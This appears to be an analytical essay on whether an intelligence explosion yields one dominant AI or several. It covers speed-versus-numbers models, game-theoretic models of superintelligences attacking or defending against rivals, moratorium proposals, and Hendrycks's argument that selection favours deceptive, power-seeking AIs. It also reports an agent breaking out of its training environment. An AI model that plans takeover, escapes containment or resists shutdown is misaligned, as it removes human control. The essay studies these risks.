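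These errors would grow if companies kept their new models private, as Kokotajlo imagined. So far Google has done the opposite, releasing four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. But a company whose unreleased models did most of its research could pull ahead without any change in the public scores.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training in which models practise tasks with checkable answers. Outsiders could then estimate how many rounds of improvement fit into a month's lead, and would have some warning if the rounds started getting shorter.

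## What speed buys and what numbers buy

Rivals slower than the leader might still compete by outnumbering it. Whether that works depends on the job, because some jobs can be sped up by adding workers and others only by using faster ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a paper on how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself, has separate sections on speed and population.

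### Returns on speed

Yudkowsky argued that what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first is time, by which he meant the chance for events to happen one after another. He called this "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed somebody to have discovered electricity first.

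Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons take part in each. Computers can perform far more steps in a row. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 performs about a hundred times as many operations in a day, one after another. Each operation is only as complicated as a multiplication, though, and a single thought may need an enormous number of them.

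As a teenager, Yudkowsky expected ever faster chips to drive the whole process. But chips had hardly become faster at sequential work since 2004, and by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more.

Fast thinkers may also have to wait for slow equipment. Physicists wait for particle accelerators, and Yudkowsky wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he believed most fields depend more on thought than on equipment, because most laboratories close at night, and somebody would keep the equipment running if it were the bottleneck. This is good evidence about researchers at their present speed, but much weaker evidence about faster ones. If a laboratory's equipment is busy for eight hours a day, researchers who work three times as fast will keep it busy around the clock, and any further speed is wasted until somebody builds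 more equipment.

Yudkowsky accepted that new instruments take time to build, but he thought a superintelligence might avoid the delay by working out how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins from commercial laboratories and using them to make molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and no molecular factories have followed. AlphaFold was not a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's route may still be possible. But AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, which suggests that even predicting protein structures required experiments as well as reasoning.

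### Returns on population

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, five strong players advised them, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. By Yudkowsky's count, the team had about 10^18 synapses and Kasparov had about 10^14. Kasparov won after four months and said he had never worked so hard in his life.

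Numbers did help the team, which played far better than its best members could have played alone. But its members could share ideas only in words. They couldn't study a position and then copy the resulting state of mind into a hundred teammates, as AIs might. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions during the game, which makes the result much weaker evidence about the effect of numbers.

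His larger example was science. He thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, and concluded that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. He admitted that this was an impression, mostly of fields outside his own.

The reason for the pattern matters more than the pattern itself. If discoveries have to build on one another, or problems get harder as fast as universities add scientists, a crowd of AIs would gain as little from its numbers as people do. But the cause may be human behaviour, such as old scientists resisting new ideas until they retire, committees funding the wrong work, and talented people holding back because somebody else already seems to occupy the important position. Yudkowsky favoured these human explanations, which suggest that humanity would be a weak opponent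 for a superintelligence. But they give no reason to expect the same weakness in a crowd of AIs, and the selection forecast is about AIs.

He also argued that humanity applies very little of its brainpower to any one problem. Seven billion brains perform roughly 10^26 synaptic operations a second, but most people aren't scientists, and scientists sleep, do paperwork and spend years learning what others already know. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to the problems that matter.

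Colossus 2, the largest data centre of 2026, allows a rough check. It can perform about 1.5 × 10^21 16-bit operations a second, one seventy-thousandth of Yudkowsky's total for humanity. If one person in a thousand does research, for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the human total shrinks about 4,200-fold. That is still about 16 times the capacity of Colossus 2, but duplicated work could easily account for the difference. So the claim is plausible for the largest data centre, though hardly for a moderately funded project. The comparison also assumes that one synaptic firing equals one chip operation, which nobody knows to be true.

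### Numerical parity in research

Computer engineers use a simple formula, Amdahl's law, for work that only partly divides. If one ordinary agent would take one unit of time to do a job, a team takes

(sequential share + divisible share / number of agents) / speed of each agent

Suppose a research programme would take one ordinary agent 1,000 years. Of that work, 900 years can be divided among agents, and the other 100 consist of steps that each depend on the one before. One team has a million agents at normal speed. Another has 10,000 agents at 100 times normal speed, so its total computing power is the same. Both teams finish the divisible work in about eight hours. The sequential steps take the first team 100 years and the second team one year.

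The formula also gives the point of numerical parity between a crowd of ordinary agents and one fast agent working alone. With a tenth of the work sequential:

| Speed of the fast agent | Ordinary agents needed for parity |
|---|---|
| 4 times normal | 6 |
| 5 times | 9 |
| 8 times | 36 |
| 9 times | 81 |
| 10 times or more | No number is enough |

If only a hundredth of the work is sequential, the crowd can keep up with agents almost 100 times as fast as its members, but adding more members can't raise that limit.

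In practice the sequential share of the work isn't fixed, because a large group can shorten some chains of steps by guessing ahead. A chemist working alone might adjust a recipe after each failure, whereas a thousand chemists could try a thousand recipes on the same day. Most of their work would be wasted, but they would save time.

Waiting for experiments also narrows the gap. If 20 of the 100 sequential years are spent on experiments that no amount of thought can shorten, the fast team needs almost 21 years instead of one, which makes it less than five times as fast as the million.

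Searching a database is unusually easy to divide among many agents. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its AI, Claude, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and biologists use to edit genes. One agent working at the same rate would have needed about two years and three months. In early October the system's function was still unknown, and discovering it may take laboratory work that more agents can't speed up much.

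The novelty of the finding is also disputed. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them. If people did choose where to look, the 950 agents sped up the work that could be divided among them, but the decision that made that work worthwhile came from people.

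### Numerical parity in a fight

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two simple models of battle. Here, F is the strength of the fast side, S is the number of slow agents, and k is the fast side's advantage in speed. The sides are evenly matched if each loses the same fraction of its strength per minute.

- Under the square law, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies attacking it. The fast side loses S per minute and the slow side loses kF. As fractions, these are S/F and kF/S, which are equal when **S² = kF²**.
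- Under the linear law, losses are proportional to the size of both sides. The fast side loses SF per minute and the slow side loses kSF. The fractions are S and kF, which are equal when **S = kF**.

If one agent acts 10,000 times as fast as each of its opponents, it takes 100 opponents to match it under the square law and 10,000 under the linear law.

Suppose a slow agent needs 10,000 minutes, about a week, to destroy an opponent, and a fast agent needs one minute. If a hundred slow agents attack together, they need 100 minutes to destroy the fast one, and it needs 100 minutes to destroy all of them. If they have to fight it one at a time, each survives for a minute and does a ten-thousandth of the necessary damage, so destroying it takes 10,000 of them.

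The choice of law can reverse the result. Under the square law, a thousand slow agents would beat the fast agent and lose about five members. Under the linear law, they would all die, and the fast agent would keep 90% of its strength.

The square law assumes that every fighter can reach every enemy, knows where the enemies are, and turns to a new target as soon as one falls. Riflemen on open ground come close to this. The linear law suits a narrow pass, where only the front ranks meet, or gunners firing blindly into an area, where a denser crowd is easier to hit. Both models assume that strength declines gradually and that nobody flees, changes sides or brings in reinforcements. The figure of 100 also assumes that the fast agent weakens as it takes damage. If it fights at full strength until it dies, it takes about 141 slow agents to match it under the square law.

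A conflict between superintelligences could break nearly all of these assumptions. A successful attack could add captured computers to the attacker's side as well as reducing the defender's numbers. If the defenders are identical copies, a million of them could be defeated as quickly as one. Some defences may also keep out any number of attackers who don't know how to get in, just as a thousand people who can't pick a lock are no better at it than one.

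Lanchester's laws also treat speed only as a higher rate of fire. An agent that thinks 10,000 times as fast could use its time to plan, hide, or delay the fight until it was sure of winning. So neither figure is a forecast, but together they show that the number of opponents needed to match the same speed advantage can vary greatly, depending on whether they can all fight at once.

### Whoever holds the hardware chooses

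A computer that can run one copy of a program at 10,000 times normal speed could, in the ideal case, run 10,000 copies at normal speed instead, so its owner can choose whichever suits the task. The comparison so far has left out this choice by treating the fast agent's speed and the slow agents' numbers as fixed.

For research with long chains of dependent steps, the owner should prefer a few fast copies. Under the linear law, strength is speed times number, which equals the total computing power however the owner divides it, so the choice makes no difference. Under the square law, strength is speed times the square of the number, so the owner should run as many slow copies as possible.

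This undermines the most encouraging result for the crowd, in which a hundred slow agents held a fast one to a draw with a hundredth of its hardware. They managed it only because the fast agent fought as a single agent. If it had split into 10,000 ordinary copies, it would have destroyed all hundred and lost, on average, half a copy. Unless something prevents the fast agent from dividing, its opponents need as much computing power as it has, and being more numerous doesn't in itself help them.

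Real hardware can't trade copies for speed one for one. When a chip reads part of a language model from its memory, it can use that part for many copies at once, so running many copies together is efficient. But each copy still has to go through its steps in order, and halving the number of copies doesn't double the speed of the rest. Yudkowsky noted in his 2001 paper that the power of parallel machines was growing faster than the speed of single chips. New hardware therefore tends to make it easier to add copies than to speed them up.

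Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, or doubling every five and a half months. It expects the pace to slow. But if every owner's capacity grows at the same rate, the smaller owners get no closer to parity with the larger ones.

Many agents may also amount to a single power, like Shulman's million copies of a loyal expert. Yudkowsky wrote "agency" instead of "agent" to include such groups. But if a million customers each direct their own copy of a model, the copies serve a million sets of aims. Even so, the developer might be able to change them all with one update.

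The present distribution of hardware favours many competitors over a single leader. OpenAI had at most about 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company with that share would need software that got 5.7 times as much work out of each chip to match all the others combined, assuming the others acted together. If efficiency doubled every year, that would take a lead of two and a half years.

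### Ten small minds or one large one

In the list of questions at the end of his 2001 paper, Yudkowsky considered whether a community of AIs would be more efficient than a single AI. He thought people assume so because human brains are all about the same size, so when a job is too big for one brain, we can only give it to several and let them talk. Yet nobody takes a job away from one human and gives it to ten chimpanzees. He asked how we would know if ten small minds used the same computing power better than one large mind.

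This is a good reply to somebody who takes the value of numbers for granted, but it isn't evidence that a large mind would do better. If minds come in only one size, nobody knows whether a larger one would be better either.

Experiments can now test parts of the question, because language models come in many sizes and can work alone or in teams. The main difficulty is that a team usually uses more computation in total than a single agent, and may do better for that reason alone.

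Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to remove this advantage. They gave four models questions that require several facts in combination, and set the same limit on thinking for one agent as for a whole team. They measured thinking in tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The teams had five designs. In some, agents worked in sequence or on separate parts of the question. In others, they debated, took different roles, or answered independently and let a judge choose. These are the average scores over both sets of questions and all four models:

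| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Teams clearly beat the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The single agent had its largest lead at 1,000 tokens, and by 10,000 the two performed almost equally. The single agent often used fewer tokens than its limit allowed, so the test may have slightly understated what one agent can do.

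Tran and Kiela also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. A summary that one agent sends another can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from, so an agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly can do at least as well as any team that passes messages. But real models use their material imperfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the material with random tokens, a team working in sequence did clearly better than one agent.

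The results also bear on the chimpanzees. On one set of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% with 500 thinking tokens. Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model, scored 26% with 10,000, and its best team scored 27%. Twenty times as much thinking, whether alone or in a team, didn't come close to making up for the difference in ability. This wasn't a fair comparison of small minds with a large one, since a token from a larger model takes more computation and the questions partly test knowledge. But the results fit Yudkowsky's suspicion better than the opposite view.

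Other tasks divide more easily. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, each with up to four agents, on six sets of practical tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The best teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, an 81% improvement. The worst teams cut it from 57% to 17% in a planning task based on Minecraft. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

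The two extremes look much like the divisible and sequential parts of Amdahl's law. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the effects on the business. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and then crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to craft the wall, although only the third agent was needed.

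Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. They tested models from 2025, and later ones can do far more alone. If the pattern still holds, adding more agents helps least on tasks that a single agent already does well.

The budgets in that experiment were only roughly equal. Its single agents averaged 7.2 turns, while its teams with a central coordinator averaged 27.7, according to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which describes a stricter test with a fixed token limit. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore have come from extra work.

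Larger teams have more to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose beyond that, while the total rose throughout. The researchers didn't measure in this test whether larger teams built better applications, so the result doesn't show that eight is the best size for a team.

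In all these experiments, every agent in a team had the same goal, which gave large groups of agents an advantage they would not have under the selection forecast.

### Whether rivals can combine in time

Under the square law, a hundred slow agents match a fast one only if they attack together. If they come in two groups of fifty, one after the other, the fast agent beats both and keeps 71% of its strength. If they come one at a time, it keeps more than 99%, and matching it takes 10,000 slow agents, as under the linear law. The advantage of numbers therefore depends on the slow agents agreeing beforehand to attack together.

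Reaching agreement is sequential because each side has to hear an offer before it can answer, so adding negotiators doesn't shorten the exchange. Ten rounds of an hour each would give an opponent that thinks 10,000 times as fast the equivalent of more than 11 years to prepare. A hundred agents also form 4,950 pairs, each of which might have something to settle. Making one agent the coordinator cuts this to 99 connections, but then the others have to wait for it. Wu and colleagues found that a team organised this way used about as many tokens as other designs but took longer to finish.

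Different aims make agreement harder still. Each member would prefer the others to do the fighting, and the fast agent can offer some of them a separate peace. If it persuades ten of the hundred to stay out of the fight, it defeats the other ninety with 44% of its strength left, and it can then break its promises to the ten.

Rivals could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance to act together whenever anyone pulls too far ahead, but they would need to see the danger early and recognise when the time had come to act. Yudkowsky thought it important to ask at what stage an AI's actions would outpace governments, which react in weeks or months, and individuals, who react in minutes or seconds. If the AI were only ten times as fast as its rivals, ten hours of negotiation would give it about four days of thinking time, and a coalition might well form. Force of numbers is therefore most useful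 when the gap in speed is small, although rivals would need it most in a fast takeoff, when they would have the least time to organise.

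## Whether the others can stop a leader

Rivals that are too slow or too divided to defeat a leader may still survive if they complete their defences before it attacks. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a series of models in which the number of superintelligences depends on this race. They consider AIs that plan, seek power and improve themselves, and assume that any AI that survives will eventually become superintelligent.

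### Lag, attack and defence

The simplest model contains two AIs. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends itself as soon as it can. The result depends on three lengths of time:

- Lag time is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
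- Defence time is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

Takeoff in this paper ends when an AI is free to pursue its own goals and able to attack or defend, which could happen before it is superintelligent. Both AIs take equally long over it, so the length of takeoff cancels out. A single power results whenever

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose a leader's attack takes 30 days from the end of its takeoff, and a follower's defence takes 10 days from the end of its own. A follower 15 days behind finishes its defence on day 25, with five days to spare. A follower 25 days behind finishes on day 35, five days too late.

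Several powers can survive only if the follower's lag behind the leader, plus the time it needs for defence, is shorter than the time the leader needs for attack. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the follower loses before it finishes its takeoff, however good its defences would have been. If defence alone takes longer than attack, the follower loses even if it starts level with the leader.

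Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days, and sees a 92% chance that the lag or the defence will take longer than the attack. A single power would emerge in those cases and might emerge in the other 8%, so its overall chance is at least 92%. In another example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, each with a small spread, and the chance of a single power is only about 0.3%.

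They give provisional reasons to expect attack to be quicker than defence. Suppose a computer system has 100 equally obvious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. But a defender that could find 99 would almost certainly be safe. Research on cybersecurity suggests that the advantage may move to the defence in this way as both sides spend more. Superintelligences might spend a great deal, so evidence from small budgets may not apply to them.

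The lag is a more serious problem for the follower. Epoch AI's scores suggested a four-month lead in November 2026. If that lead lasted into takeoff, the follower would survive only if an attack took at least four months longer than a defence.

### When the AIs can choose

A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. In the next model, each AI weighs the value of every outcome by its probability. Write V for the value the leader gives to victory, N for the value of not attacking and F for the value of a failed attack. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is greater than

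(N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose a leader values victory at 100 and not attacking at 20. If it values a failed attack at 0, it will attack only when it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%. If it values a failed attack at −100, that threshold rises to 60%, and at −1,000 it rises to about 93%.

A failed attempt could hurt the leader badly if the rival retaliated or stopped trading. The follower's decision is easier because losing would be permanent. It should defend itself if there is even a small chance of being ready in time, provided that defence takes few resources.

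Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then allow either AI to attack, defend or do neither, which changes little. The follower's attack starts late, so it succeeds only if attack time plus lag time is less than the leader's defence time. Even then, the leader may attack first. The leader rarely defends, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. If a failed attack left it far worse off, defence would be a much better option.

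An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, because its attack is less likely to succeed and somebody else may already be preparing one. Additional rivals have a similar effect, since a single power has to defeat all of them. A leader with a 90% chance against each of ten rivals has a 35% chance of beating all ten if the results are independent. If all ten run the same software, the chance stays close to 90%.

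The AIs cannot make a deal in any of these models. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption with the standard explanation that wars happen because each side hides its strength and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. A follower that gave up half its computers in exchange for peace would only make the leader's next attack easier. Goldstein later applied the same explanation to conflict between AIs and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and added that AI capabilities are hard to measure.

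They recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their opponents' abilities, to make them less confident of winning. This advice depends heavily on the assumption that AIs can't bargain. If they can, the same uncertainty could cause wars that better information would have prevented.

### The three assumptions in the model

The length of takeoff cancels out here, so a slow takeoff matters only if it changes the other times. In an example from the paper, the attack takes 100 days, the defence 50 and the lag 51, so the follower is ready after 101 days and the leader wins by a day. If the AIs have fewer resources, attack and defence might each take 50% longer. The attack would then take 150 days and the follower would be ready after 126, so both would survive. But if the slowdown also makes the lag 50% longer, the follower needs 151.5 days and loses again.

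A slowdown helps the follower only if it adds more time to the leader's attack than to the follower's lag and defence combined. If the attack is faster than the defence to begin with, slowing both by the same proportion cannot save the follower.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the shape of takeoff makes no difference either, whereas Bostrom thought that a lead could become decisive if progress accelerated towards the end. Their result differs because they assume that an attack always succeeds against an undefended rival and always fails against a defended one. They accept that the shape might matter if the stronger side were merely more likely to win.

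Late development affects all three times. More projects should mean a shorter lag, because somebody is likely to be close behind the leader. Engineers would also have had years to find and repair weaknesses, which could give the follower a head start on its defence. But a world full of powerful computers gives the leader more to capture, which could shorten the attack.

In these models, greater numbers help the leader's rivals only weakly. Extra rivals divide the leader's attention and make it harder to defeat everyone, but unlike the slow agents in Lanchester's laws, they never combine their strength, and a defended AI doesn't help an undefended one. The models may therefore underestimate a well-organised coalition, though they also leave out the possibility that a leader grows stronger with each rival it defeats.

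### Whether several powers would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want to make rule by a single superintelligence less likely because they think having several would be safer for humanity. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one survives, humanity has a 10% chance of a good ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

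The strongest objection is that humanity takes the risk of a single power only once, whereas the danger of war among several powers may never end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of fighting between AIs. If the chance of a war that killed everyone were 5% per decade, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10% after about 450 years. Their argument therefore depends on lasting peace among the several powers.

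It also needs the AIs to differ, because many copies of one design would be no safer than a single one.

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, doubted that having several superintelligences rather than one would call for different safety methods. Commenting on Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* (2016), she argued that a method that made several superintelligences cooperate with people could probably make one cooperate too. Hoffman found this plausible but not certain. He compared AIs to companies, which do more harm as monopolies, and imagined several large AIs that watched one another and blocked any attempt to break the rules.

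### What people do when they expect a winner

Ben Hoffman's essay begins with agents that try to increase their power as fast as possible without looking ahead. Forming a singleton might then be infeasible or require too many resources, it might be so easy that it happens without anyone intending it, or it might be feasible only with an extraordinary effort.

Hoffman argues that conquest is often a bad investment for people because it is expensive and the most valuable resource is often the other person. An AI could fill a defeated rival's computers with copies of itself, so it would lose less of what it captured. But the victim might rig its hardware or software to become useless after capture, and others might punish the attacker.

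Foresight makes little difference if a singleton is infeasible. If one is likely to form anyway, people who see it coming may try to delay the leading project, overtake it, or persuade it to serve their goals. Foresight matters most if a singleton is possible but would take extraordinary effort, because somebody who sees the possibility may decide that total control is worth that effort.

Suppose ten equal powers would each keep 10% of the world's resources if they stayed at peace. If they all race for control, the race destroys 30% of everything and each has a one in ten chance of winning the remaining 70%, so each can expect only 7% on average. They would all do better not to race, but a power that stays out while another wins gets nothing. One project that wrongly believes it can win may be enough to start the race. Secrecy makes matters worse because everybody has to worry about projects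 they can't see.

The others could join forces against whoever gets ahead. Hoffman points out that they would have to detect the leader early enough to act. They might also share discoveries so that their coalition advanced faster than anyone outside it. A failed attempt to stop the leader could be worse than none, since the leader might respond by rushing and neglecting safety.

Secrecy has opposite effects in the two accounts. In one, an AI that doesn't know its position has a reason to defend itself. In the other, a project that hasn't yet built its AI has a reason to hurry, and its rivals can't unite against a leader they haven't identified.

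States might also try to stop a leader by force. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports a prediction by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, against a rival's data centres to prevent it from building superintelligence first. Existing states could do this without a takeoff of their own, but the length of the leader's takeoff would matter because they would need time to notice the danger and agree on a response. If that took three months, they could act during a two-year takeoff but not a two-week one.

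Even a coalition that stopped the leader might not keep the world multipolar. Bostrom would count a permanent coalition as a singleton, and so would Owen Cotton-Barratt, who commented on Hoffman's essay.

### A moratorium between two states

People might also try to slow the takeoff by agreement. The usual objection is that each country gains by continuing while the other stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this isn't always true. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control, which is equally disastrous for both states, but there is no such risk if a pausing state wins.

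Each state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between them. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/uncertainty))

The gap between the two states combines computing power, research progress and wealth. A given gap matters less when there is more uncertainty about what building a superintelligence requires. With no gap, each state wins half the time. If two equal states diverge because one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 82% when the uncertainty is 0.1.

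The remaining quantities are the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and the cost of catastrophe. A cost of 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. Working through the formulas with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1 gives these results:

| What the states do | Cost if they are equal | Cost if the leader has an 88% chance |
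|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Each pauses only if it expects the other to ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| The leader pauses and the follower races ("Subversion") | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

How to make a moratorium hold depends on which of these worlds the states are in. In the Trust world, inspections might be enough, because each state wants to pause if it can be sure the other has. In the Subversion world, inspections would only confirm that the follower was racing, so the leader would have to make losing less bad, for instance by promising to share the benefits. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, the leader in the right-hand column could expect the follower to pause at a cost of 2.2 instead of 3.6.

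The model's assumptions favor a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins the race, but the extra care is assumed to have removed all the danger. If a pause produced no reliable safety method, the states would have much less reason to accept it. The model also includes only two states, which choose once, and the race stops as soon as either succeeds. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a stable pause harder to reach.

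They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert warnings, new government safety institutes and opinion polls. In one poll, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This is evidence of concern, but we can't tell from it whether a government would put the cost at 1 or at 9.

### Raising people along with machines

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) proposed making people more intelligent at the same rate as AI. The AI would improve itself in steps. Before each new step, it would devise a test to compare its intelligence with that of humans, then find a way to raise people to its level, perhaps with drugs, implants or nanotechnology. Everyone would become superintelligent by today's standards without anyone being superintelligent compared with the rest.

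Cortese saw that AIs would naturally improve themselves faster than people could. An AI can change itself by rewriting a file, whereas people need physical changes to their brains. Changing a brain too quickly might also break the continuity between a person's past and future self, while an AI need not care about its own continuity.

He thought his plan would avoid the need for an AI whose goals survive repeated self-improvement, but the AI's goal of waiting for humans would have to survive every change to its own mind. Every other advanced AI would have to wait too. If upgrading people takes a year per step and an AI alone needs a week, a single AI that does not wait completes 52 steps while the others complete one.

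Equality wouldn't guarantee peace either. In the polarity models, even two AIs with no lag end up as one if attack is quicker than defence. If one person in a million used their new intelligence to attack others, a population of eight billion would contain 8,000 attackers. Cortese's plan would therefore also need either strong defences or an authority able to enforce the rules, and he wanted to avoid such an authority.

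### Limits the laboratories might share

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a less demanding link between human and machine ability, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Before passing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

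A shared limit could let rivals catch up as well as slow the takeoff. If the leaders stop at a threshold for seven months, a rival seven months behind reaches it too, and they start the next stage together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes such a limit, also describes commercial competition as a protection against concentrated power.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large amount of data. He published the company's scores, though he acknowledged that they would show competitors where it stood. In Hoffman's terms, such openness makes a leader easier to detect, and in the polarity models it could also make a leader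 more confident that it was ahead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) uses his figures to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a "loss", the logarithm of perplexity, of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5.

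A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o1. Kaplan warned that such a limit might also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each laboratory currently measures its loss on its own private code, so models from two companies can have equal scores without being equally capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which is compatible with Kaplan's criticism.

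A better measure wouldn't be enough. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, is too dismissive in calling it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, when an agent broke out of the closed environment used to train it. But one company's voluntary pause doesn't bind its competitors. Hendrycks, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, argues that voluntary pauses by industry can't stop governments from racing for military dominance.

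For the limits to hold, laboratories would need tests that include later training, and inspectors with access to unreleased models. Kaplan's reply discusses placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The agreement would also have to cover every developer close enough to overtake the others during a halt, including those in China, and the penalty for cheating would have to outweigh what a developer could gain by it. Otherwise, a laboratory that secretly worked through a six-month halt could end it six months ahead of those that stopped.

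## Whether selection rules when many powers survive

If the agreements fail, all three assumptions hold and the world stays multipolar, its future could still be explained either by what capable actors wanted or by what selection favoured. The first explanation would fit a world in which a few dozen powers plan carefully and get most of what they want, even though none of them rules.

### Hendrycks's argument

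*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes the fullest case for the second explanation. It argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Even if some developers built altruistic AIs, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them.

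By "selfish" he means any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. This includes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat the ant. It also includes an AI that puts people out of work, or one that is generous to other AIs but not to humans. The definition is so wide that the conclusion partly follows from it. A program that replaces a thousand clerks counts as selfish even if it is doing exactly what its owner asked. The more alarming claim is that AIs will deceive people, seek power and make themselves hard to switch off.

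To support the first premise, Hendrycks goes through Lewontin's three conditions. AIs will differ, because companies and armies want them for different jobs. New AIs will resemble old ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse data and methods that worked. And some designs will spread faster than others. He compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer kept losing users until Microsoft released its final version in 2022, and its replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

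He then imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it will usually do better and other companies will copy it. War could have a similar effect. Commanders who expect certain defeat without autonomous weapons might accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

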